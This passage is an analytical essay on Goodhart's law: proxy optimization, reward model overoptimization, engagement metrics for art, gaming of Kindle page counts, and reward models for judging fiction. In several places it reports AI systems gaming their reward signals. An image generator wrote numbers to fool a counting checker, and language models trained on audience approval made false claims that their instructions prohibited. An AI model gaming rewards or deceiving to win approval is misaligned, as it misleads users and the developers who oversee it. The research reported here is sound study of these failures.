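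Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's overall value is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with 3 for each of the two measured attributes and 6.4 for each of the two omitted ones, a total of 18.8. Optimizing the proxy at first raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still go up. At the proxy's maximum, the measured attributes are at 7.07, the omitted ones are at zero, and the total is 14.1, well below the initial 18.8. The last stretch is the most wasteful, since raising each measured attribute from 7 to 7.07 lowers each omitted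 one from 1 to zero.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimization eventually leaves the person worse off than any level one cares to name:

1. The proxy stays fixed, and the optimizer pushes it as high as it will go.
2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can bring this about.
3. At least one omitted attribute has enough room to fall.

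If diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, the website does not fully meet the third condition, which is why its losses stop at 14.1. The second condition can also fail. If two attributes trade one for one and the person always cares twice as much about the measured one, every exchange in its favor is a gain. The theorem therefore applies to goals that need some balance between their parts. Most of what people want from art or government probably fits that description, but this is an assumption about the goal that needs an argument in each case.

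Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has a list of what the proxy omits. People can instead keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the moment. Small steps are then guaranteed to bring improvement, provided that the machine neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can respond. On the website, someone would have to notice that diversity was running low before it ran out, which requires a way to observe diversity even though it is not in the proxy.

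### How often the goal declines in simulations

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran a large set of simulations to find out how often the outcomes these theorems allow actually occur. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it rewards for what it does. The simulated agents acted in small artificial worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, a path along a cliff edge, and branching trees. For each world, the researchers drew a true reward at random and a second reward, then blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, ranging from close copies of the true reward to nearly unrelated ones. They then optimized each proxy at increasing strength and recorded the true reward.

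The runs produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, while in the rest it typically kept rising. These results count against the idea that optimizing an imperfect proxy must end in a decline. The percentage doesn't estimate how often real metrics fail, because it depends on the mix of worlds and proxies, and real designers do not draw their rewards at random.

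Their explanation is geometric. Every way of behaving corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, like the solid of permitted plans in linear programming, and every reward is a direction in which the points get better. Suppose a person stands in the middle of a flat room, where the goal's direction is due north and the proxy's direction is 60 degrees east of north. If they walk in the proxy's direction, each metre takes them half a metre north, until they reach a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. They can still raise the proxy by sliding south-east along the wall, but each metre then raises it by 0.26 units and takes them 0.71 metres south.

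The decline begins at the wall, where the proxy also starts to rise more slowly. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to design a rule for early stopping, which means ending the optimization before the proxy reaches its maximum. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below its gain in open space multiplied by the sine of this limit. For a limit of 60 degrees, the sine is 0.87, so the walker stops at the wall.

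The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It loses reward because it guards against every goal within the permitted angle. If the true goal had been 60 degrees to the other side of the proxy, sliding along the wall would have gained 0.97 metres per metre, and the walker would have stopped unnecessarily. The rule also needs a correct limit on the angle. A designer who overestimates the proxy may get no protection, and estimating the angle requires an independent way to judge the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

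### Overoptimization of reward models

Language models supplied a more realistic test, because developers train them against reward models that only approximate human judgement. Having people judge thousands of outputs at every stage of training would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimized language models against these proxies, and then scored the results with the gold-standard model.

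They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the optimized model's choice of outputs has moved from the original model's. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning has the form

gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.7 and is back at its starting level by *d* = 7.4.

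Developers commonly try to control this with regularization, here by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model diverges from its original version. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It could limit how far the model moved, much as stopping training early would.

Removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues tested methods such as direct preference optimization and found that the same formula fitted their results. They also tried correcting for length, since models trained on preferences can learn to win by writing more, but this did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. GPT-4 judged the outputs, so the measure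 of quality was itself a proxy for human opinion.

In the most recent work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examine to what extent better data can delay the turning point. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses with a language model, drew samples of various sizes, and looked up the gold score of the response that the proxy rated highest in each sample.

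They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. For picking the best of *n* responses, *K* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to 1.4 for 10 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. The square root of *K* therefore about doubles between them, just as the quality of the publisher's choice did with normal errors. Data improves matters very slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

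The formula fitted the experiments well, explaining 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The theory behind the formula assumes that gold scores are normally distributed and does not cover the heavy-tailed cases in which selection can go most badly wrong. Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to locate each peak, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do. They advise letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a tighter limit wastes some of the data and a looser one risks overoptimization.

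### Is the strong form the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much broader conclusion. They argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly and that no objective captures everything its developers intend. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. Since nobody can find the turning point in advance, they want to limit how far developers optimize such systems. They also predict a loss of human control, which depends on further assumptions about what capable AI agents would try to do.

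They are right that a gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable, and they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions. But their claim that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal does not follow from the results they cite. When the publisher's reader makes normal errors with a variance of 9, the errors have a thicker tail than the quality of the manuscripts, yet searching more still finds better manuscripts. Not knowing the shape of the tail is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy.

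They would have a stronger case if they relied more on feedback, which they mention but set aside. A system that changes the people it serves can create large errors that never appeared in testing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimated how quickly this happens but was otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy's correlation with the goal was 0.8, which most people would call good. Yet the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest proxy score can give a terrible result even when the proxy correlates well with the goal.

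*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, provides some further support. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, an agent in the paper's model that optimizes over a very large set of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. A more capable system can reach more outcomes, including more of the rare ones where its proxy is badly wrong, so a proxy that worked for a weaker system may fail for a stronger one.

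Developers can't know where to set a general limit on optimization unless they know where the turning point is, and experiments by Karwowski and colleagues show that stopping too soon can give up a large share of the benefit. Instead of setting the limit in advance, developers can have people judge a sample of outputs at intervals and stop when those judgements get worse while the proxy is still rising. This works best when the harm shows up quickly and the judges agree on what they are looking for.

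## What happens when art is made to maximize hours of engagement?

That kind of checking is often difficult with art. A viewer may take years to decide what a film meant to them, and critics disagree about what makes a film good. Viewing-time figures are available overnight and don't depend on a critic's judgment, so they appeal to anyone training an AI.

In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, C. Thi Nguyen recalls meeting a group who were developing creative AI to make "good art". He asked one of them how they measured good art, and they said they used Netflix data on engagement hours, the time an audience spends watching. Nguyen objected that art can move people, teach them or shake them to the core, and that viewing time does not necessarily track any of this. A system trained on it might mostly learn to be addictive. They replied that if he showed them a large dataset with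 a better measure of good art, they would use it. He thinks it very unlikely that such a dataset will ever exist.

Farrell and Shalizi retell the story in one sentence and call these people Netflix researchers. Nguyen says only that they used Netflix data, so they may not have worked for Netflix. He doesn't give a date, name the system or describe anything it made. The story is one remembered conversation, which shows that some developers thought this way but not what happened to the art.

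Training a generator on viewing hours would also be difficult in practice, because Netflix only has figures for shows that people have already watched. The developers would need a second model to predict hours for new work, much as a reward model predicts which answer a person would prefer. The generator would then be trained to raise a prediction of viewing hours, which are themselves a proxy.

Total hours also depend on length. If a million people watch a 90-minute film to the end, it gets 1.5 million hours. If 100,000 people finish a 60-hour series, it gets 6 million, four times as many from a tenth of the audience. Dividing by the number of viewers makes the film look even worse, with 1.5 hours per viewer against 60 for the series.

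### Craft and devices

An invented example shows how maximizing hours can help viewers at first and harm them later. Suppose a generator divides a budget between craft, *a*, and devices that make it hard to stop, *b*, such as breaking off every episode in the middle of a crisis. The results are

hours = 2√*a* + *b*

value to the viewer = 4√*a* − *b*

The square root gives craft diminishing returns. The first unit of craft adds two hours, and it takes three more units to add another two. Devices add one hour per unit without limit, and each unit makes the viewer slightly worse off. The table shows the results when the generator spends each budget to maximize hours. The last column shows the value it could have produced by spending the whole budget on craft.

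| Budget | Craft | Devices | Hours | Value | Value if all spent on craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 11 | −5 | 12.6 |

The turning point comes at a budget of 1. Additional craft adds hours at a rate of 1/√*a* per unit, which is more than one until *a* reaches 1 and less than one afterwards, while devices always add one hour per unit. The generator therefore puts its first unit into craft and everything after that into devices. Up to this point, value is always twice the number of hours, so a developer who tested only small budgets would find a perfect correlation between them. Beyond it, every extra hour reduces the value to the viewer by one unit.

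The craft never gets worse in this example, since the generator still spends one unit on it at a budget of 10. The viewer loses because the proxy rewards something they would rather not have, whereas the recommendation website in the previous section did harm by neglecting what its proxy left out. Hours and value can rise together, since spending all 10 units on craft would also raise hours, to 6.3. If the generator had no devices to spend on, maximizing hours would give the viewer the best possible result.

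### Why people keep watching

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation for why anyone would sit through eleven hours that leave them worse off. It starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If it were a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

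Their model gives a person an impulsive side and a reflective side. The person consumes a stream of items, such as videos. After each item, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. The reflective side stays interested with probability *q* after each item. While its interest lasts, an item is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. If the person visits at all, then

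expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the person wants, and the second covers the part after they have had enough, when they continue on impulse.

Let *W* be 1, *v* be 2 and *q* be 0.8. With no moreishness, a session lasts five items and is worth 5. Raising *p* to 0.75 lengthens the session to eight items and lowers its value to 2. When *p* reaches 5/6, the session lasts ten items and is worth nothing. Above that, a visit has negative value. The person's reflective side, which decides whether to visit, anticipates this, so the person quits. Engagement climbs steadily to its peak and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to users who are on a platform constantly until the day they delete their accounts.

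The platform could also have reached ten items by making its content interesting for longer. With *q* at 0.9 and no moreishness, a session lasts ten items and is worth 10. Session length alone does not distinguish this case from the one in which the person gets nothing.

Compelling content isn't always bad for people in this model. Suppose that more compelling items are also more enjoyable, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. The value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 as its length grows from five items to six, and falls back to zero between 13 and 14 items. Someone who maximizes length can still go wrong, but only after a stretch in which longer sessions were better for people.

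The platform in the model aims to make its users happy and ignores advertising revenue. It fails because it treats what people do as a record of what they want. But the model also limits the harm, since nobody visits if they expect to end up worse off. A viewer could end up at −5, as in the invented example, only by misjudging what the next session will be like. Kleinberg and colleagues also openly choose to treat the reflective side's wishes as the person's true preferences, and a defender of engagement could reject that choice.

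### What engagement ranking selects

Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, so researchers can compare the results with what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted several kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

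Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, which on a bell curve would move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, which would move an average tweet down to about the 43rd percentile. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Time spent was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

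The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Readers reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Strong feeling would not count as a failure in art, since people go to tragedies partly to be upset, so the ratings are better evidence of a mismatch than the emotions are.

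Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's ratings. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and ranking by it may have given them a more comfortable view of politics. The pool of tweets was small, the volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study measured single moments instead of months of use.

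A more recent study suggests that the kind of engagement also matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) examines the feeds of 715 American X users, collected in September and October 2024. The study used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition, caring or personal security, and compared these with the values each user claimed to hold. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. In a replication, the correlation was still negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

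People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. Their replies matched those values far less, presumably because people often reply to argue, yet code that Twitter released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguing with posts leads the algorithm to show users more of the same, but they have not tested this causally, and only 149 participants supplied the engagement data. If they are right, a company could improve its ranking a good deal by changing the weights, without finding a new measure of quality. There is less room to do this with hours of viewing, because an hour counts the same whether the viewer was enthralled or irritated.

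### Paying authors by the page

Ranking only chooses among existing posts, but payment can change what people make. Amazon has run something close to an experiment on this with Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that lends self-published books to readers and pays the authors from a shared monthly fund. Before July 2015, an author earned a fee for every reader who got past the first 10 percent of a book (Fortune, 2015). This favoured short books, because a reader gets through 10 percent of a pamphlet in a minute or two, and the writer of a long novel earned no more when a reader finished it.

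Amazon then began paying for each page a customer read for the first time. It said in an announcement reprinted by BroadwayWorld that authors had asked for payment that better reflected the length of books and how much of them people read. Pages read were a clearly better proxy than the old rule for whether readers liked a book. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) quotes the novelist J. A. Konrath, who made $2,892 from one novel in July under the new system. He explained that people seemed to like the book and therefore tended to finish it.

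Fortune reported that other writers feared payment by the page would reward cliff-hangers over more complex books. The Authors Guild warned in *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* that the change could slash the earnings of entire classes of authors. A poetry collection has few pages, and Amazon pays only for the first reading of each, however often a reader returns to them.

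The most blatant gaming exploited how Amazon counted pages and had little to do with how anyone wrote. *Amazon Unlimited Fraud*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, explained that a Kindle can detect which page a reader is on but not whether they have read it, so Amazon paid according to the furthest page reached. An author could produce an enormous book and trick the reader into jumping to the end. According to Axios' *How romance writers hijacked Amazon's Kindle Unlimited* (2018), some romance authors padded their books with large type, wide spacing and recycled or ghostwritten material, a practice known as book stuffing. An author could earn about $14 from a book of 3,000 pages, the most that Kindle Unlimited allowed.

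That comes to just under half a cent a page, so a reader who finishes an unpadded 300-page novel earns its author about $1.40. If Amazon pays by the furthest page reached, a reader who opens a stuffed book and taps a link to its last page earns the author ten times as much in a few seconds. One critic told GeekWire about a book in which the advertised title made up less than 20 percent of the file. The last page offered a free book, and the table of contents drew attention to the offer.

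Stuffing also hurts honest authors, because everyone is paid out of the same fund. Suppose two authors each have 1,000 pages read in a month and share $10 equally. If one of them pads the count to 4,000, the honest author's share drops from $5 to $2, even though that author's readers read as much as before. Amazon has responded through private arbitration. Publishers Weekly reported complaints against five people, one of whom Amazon accused of trying to manipulate the count of pages read. Jane Friedman reports in *Amazon Wins Arbitration against at Least One Bad Actor in Kindle Unlimited* that Amazon won at least one case.

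These cases show that people will game a reading count for money. They show much less about whether the books people did read got better or worse. Konrath's sales and the stuffed romances are anecdotes, and padding a file exploited a flaw in how Amazon counted pages, which better software could largely fix. But a novelist who ends every chapter on a cliff-hanger increases the number of pages people actually read, so an audit of the count won't detect the tactic.

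AI makes padding much easier to produce. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that self-published writers already work far faster than traditionally published ones, and that language models are far faster still. Dataconomy (2023) described people using AI-generated books to collect page royalties, and noted that removing the books achieved little because the culprits could upload more. It is hard to say how much of today's generated fiction the payment rule attracts. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) studies fiction on Amazon, but its dataset does not separate pages read through Kindle Unlimited from ordinary purchases.

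### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to Nguyen's case by training language models directly on an audience's reactions. Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. A third model then played twenty simulated people, each with a written biography, who explained what they thought of the two versions and picked one.

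El and Zou used two training methods. In the simpler one, they fine-tuned the model on whichever version the majority chose. In the other, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought. They told the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards they compared each trained model with its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of the choices above 50 percent, which is what each model would get if they did equally well.

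| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the false claims were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article's figure was at least 78. False claims in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. Llama's posts also won more often after training but contained fewer false claims, so a model could appeal more to this audience without making more false claims.

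In their more alarming summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Only the two engagement figures come from the same model trained the same way. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model.

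The audiences were also simulated, and the results depended on how they were described. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. On average, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show how customers would react on finding that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences might punish invented facts.

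The experiment did not involve art, and choosing the better of two messages differs from watching for hours. It is still useful because the models made false claims that nobody requested and that their instructions prohibited. The generator in the invented example had its devices from the start, but training on approval alone made some of these models more likely to use one.

### In defence of hours

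People can usually do something else with their evening, so the time they give to a show is some evidence that they value it. Konrath was probably right about why readers finished his novel, and the Twitter users did rate the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall. Like ticket sales, hours are also hard for an insider to fake in favour of a friend. A generator that learned from hours would probably make better shows than one that learned from nothing, if it optimized only lightly. But stopping early is clearer evidence than watching for hours. A viewer who abandons a film halfway through fairly clearly didn't like it, while one who watches six episodes in a night may be delighted or may just be unable to stop.

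Popular art can be very good, and the line between craft and devices is less sharp than the invented example suggests. Dickens published his novels in instalments and had good reason to make readers want the next one. Suspense is part of the pleasure of a thriller, so removing everything that made it hard to put down would make it worse. These examples show that gripping work can be good, but not that making it more gripping always improves it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, value can start to fall even when the most compelling items are also the most enjoyable.

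A company does not have to want good art. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes platforms that depend on attention for their advertising revenue. They broadly aim to keep people entertained, but they need a more specific number to decide which post to show next. If a company simply wants hours of engagement, then hours are its goal rather than a proxy, and the optimizer is working as intended. Viewers may still lose out, but the cause is a conflict between them and the company, not a failure of measurement. The people Nguyen met cannot use this defence, because they said they were trying to make good art.

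Even a company that cares only about money may be wrong to maximize hours, because a streaming service, for example, needs its subscribers to renew. In the model, impulse determines when a session ends, but reflection determines whether a person begins another, so coming back is better evidence of value than staying on. Still, coming back shows only that people expect a visit to be worth more than nothing.

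A defender might add that it is condescending to tell people they don't really want what they choose to watch. That is a fair objection to critics who would replace the audience's taste with their own. It is weaker when viewers themselves say they regret the time, as some do, though the reordered tweets are a reason not to treat such statements as infallible either.

Nguyen's objection to defining good art by hours still holds, and raising hours may still harm viewers. But hours are not worthless, and raising them need not do harm. Whether it does depends on whether the generator has devices available and how hard it optimizes for hours. A generator that can test thousands of versions of a scene is more likely than a human writer to find such devices, even if nobody has thought of them before.

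The developers' challenge to Nguyen also assumed that a measure needs a large dataset to be useful. They could keep using hours and also ask a few hundred viewers, a week later, whether they were glad they had spent the time. There would be far too few answers to train a generator on, but they could distinguish the ten-item session worth 10 from the one worth nothing.

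## Can artistic quality be measured better than by engagement?

The developers who told Nguyen they would use a better dataset now have several to choose from. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled one with 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. It covers stories, jokes, news articles and other kinds of work, and it records book deals, prizes and editors' picks as well as readers' votes. The developers could use these judgements of quality instead of hours of engagement, but they would still have to decide whose judgements to use and test whether a score built from them stays accurate when a generator is trained to raise it.

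### Ordinary readers and trained writers

The simplest method is to show people two works and ask which is better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, did this with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and 131 members of the public. The writers and language models both wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Judges then compared unlabelled human and AI versions of the same passage. Three of the writers and five lay readers judged each pair, no writer judged their own work, and the majority decided.

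When the models had only a prompt with twenty sample passages, the experts preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of 150 pairs, and the lay readers did in 44 percent. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned one model, GPT-4o, on the books of 30 living authors, the experts preferred the AI version in 62 percent of 90 pairs, and the lay readers did in 69 percent. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay readers consistently preferred AI. That is too strong for the first comparison, because chance could easily produce a split of 44 to 56.

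The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, though Wallace was famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice and what particular images did for the passage. Experts often noticed the same things as one another. In a related study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), two of three trained readers objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti.

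Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 for lay readers. If each version wins about half the time, two experts agree on roughly 71 to 84 percent of pairs, and two lay readers on roughly 54 to 61 percent.

Averaging can make up for noisy judges. If *r* is the typical correlation between two judges, the reliability of the average of *n* judges is

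*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.15, five lay readers give a reliability of 0.47 and 25 give 0.82, which is better than the 0.75 from three experts with *r* = 0.5. A company can therefore get a stable score by asking enough lay readers. But that score will measure what lay readers like, and adding more of them won't bring it any closer to the experts' view.

Experts can be wrong, and some of their agreement may come from similar schooling. Their quick choices can also conflict with their own standards. One writer, after learning that a passage they preferred was AI-generated, worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual. A slower procedure may help. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a protocol by Chakrabarty and other colleagues that replaces the single verdict with 14 yes-or-no tests of a story's creativity. Judges agree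 moderately on each test and strongly on the total.

Experts are expensive, though. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten judgements of writing quality. At that rate, three judgements per pair would cost $22.50, or $900,000 for a training set of 40,000 pairs.

### Reward models for stories

A reward model fitted to people's choices can score new work at almost no cost. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also avoided paying for the choices by building *LitBench* from votes on a Reddit forum where users write stories for a shared prompt. They paired stories whose votes differed by at least a quarter, and required the winner to have been posted later, so that longer visibility couldn't explain its win. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner had been the longer story in 65 percent of pairs. A model trained on about a million pairs without the length correction did worse than one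 trained on the 43,827 corrected pairs, and mostly picked the longer story.

The study's best reward model chose the more popular story in 78 percent of 2,480 test pairs. In a second test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the reward model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They preferred the highest-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 percent. This is a modest result, because comparing the best and worst of 64 should have made the test easy. Either the stories were rather alike or much of what the model had learned about Reddit stories didn't apply to them.

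Agreement with experts can be lower still. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced pairs of texts matched so that grammar, factual mistakes and length give no clue to which one experts preferred. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours on a common rubric, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair counted only if two of three annotators agreed on the winner. Standard reward models picked the winner 52.7 percent of the time, barely above chance, so much of their apparent ability to judge writing had evidently come from detecting errors.

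Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before judging did much better on those pairs, but in LitBench written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, so there is no settled method. Better labels also help. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that existing language models and reward models were close to chance at judging writing quality. A reward model trained on professional writers' edits of AI text did much better, and its scores agreed with the judgements of other professionals.

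### How much of taste can be written down?

Developers can also give a language model written criteria instead of training it to judge. In one prompt, Fein and colleagues asked for a comparison of imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight; in another, they asked which story Reddit would prefer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these judges, agreed with the votes 73 percent of the time, but it did no better than chance on the AI-generated stories. Newer models may well do better.

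A more capable judge would still be limited by its criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated this limit by comparing three ways of predicting which texts people reward. The first used only measurements a program can make, such as length. The second added written criteria applied by a language model. The third could also learn directly from the texts and people's choices. Written criteria accounted for at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in mathematics, code, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review.

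Spangher and colleagues checked whether they had missed good criteria with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. If a search keeps returning criteria it has already found, few are left, and they estimated that the rest would add too little to close the gap. The other explanations they tested did not account for the remaining gap, but they don't claim that it is the unspoken knowledge of good judges. They also found that preference models lost more of the unstated part of taste as the stated criteria got more weight, while emphasizing the unstated part did not cause a similar loss of the stated part. A rubric can therefore do harm even if every item on it is sensible, by drawing attention away from what it leaves out.

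### Training generators on taste

Some developers have gone on to train story generators with such scores. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 pairs of stories compared by professional screenwriters to build a reward model. The model writes an explanation before choosing between two stories, and its choices matched human judgements 68 percent of the time. They used it to train a story generator with 72 billion parameters, and report that the generator beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality. This supports the developers' approach, because the score was based on professional writers' judgements and raising it seems to have produced better stories.

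But the reward model is wrong about roughly one pair in three, and its errors may not be spread evenly. To get more training data, Li and colleagues had several AI models label further pairs and kept only the pairs on which all the models agreed. This removes unreliable labels, but also works that divide opinion, which may include the most original ones.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models and AI judges tracked the average rating less well when people disagreed or when the responses were of similar quality. Some of the drop for similar responses is inevitable, since there is less difference to detect. It still matters for training, because once a generator has learned to avoid bad stories, training mostly compares decent ones, where the reward model is less reliable.

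Image generators can go wrong when they are trained too long on an automated score. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black and colleagues rewarded a generator when another AI model confirmed that a picture contained the requested number of animals. The generator learned to fool the checker by writing something like the number on the picture. Also in 2023, Kevin Clark and colleagues trained a generator on an aesthetic score fitted to people's ratings of pictures. When they trained it for too long, it kept producing similar high-scoring images. This loss of variety is harder to spot than the counting trick, because each image could look good by itself.

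### When many makers adapt to one judge

A fixed score can also change what people make even when no generator is trained on it. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated writers who want an AI system to rank their web pages highly. The pages covered six areas, including books, video games and news. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked the pages competing to answer the same query. A simple statistical model then found which five of 25 measurable features best distinguished the top tenth. The simulation selected about 29 percent of the other pages for rewriting to resemble the top tenth, and a separate model judged quality.

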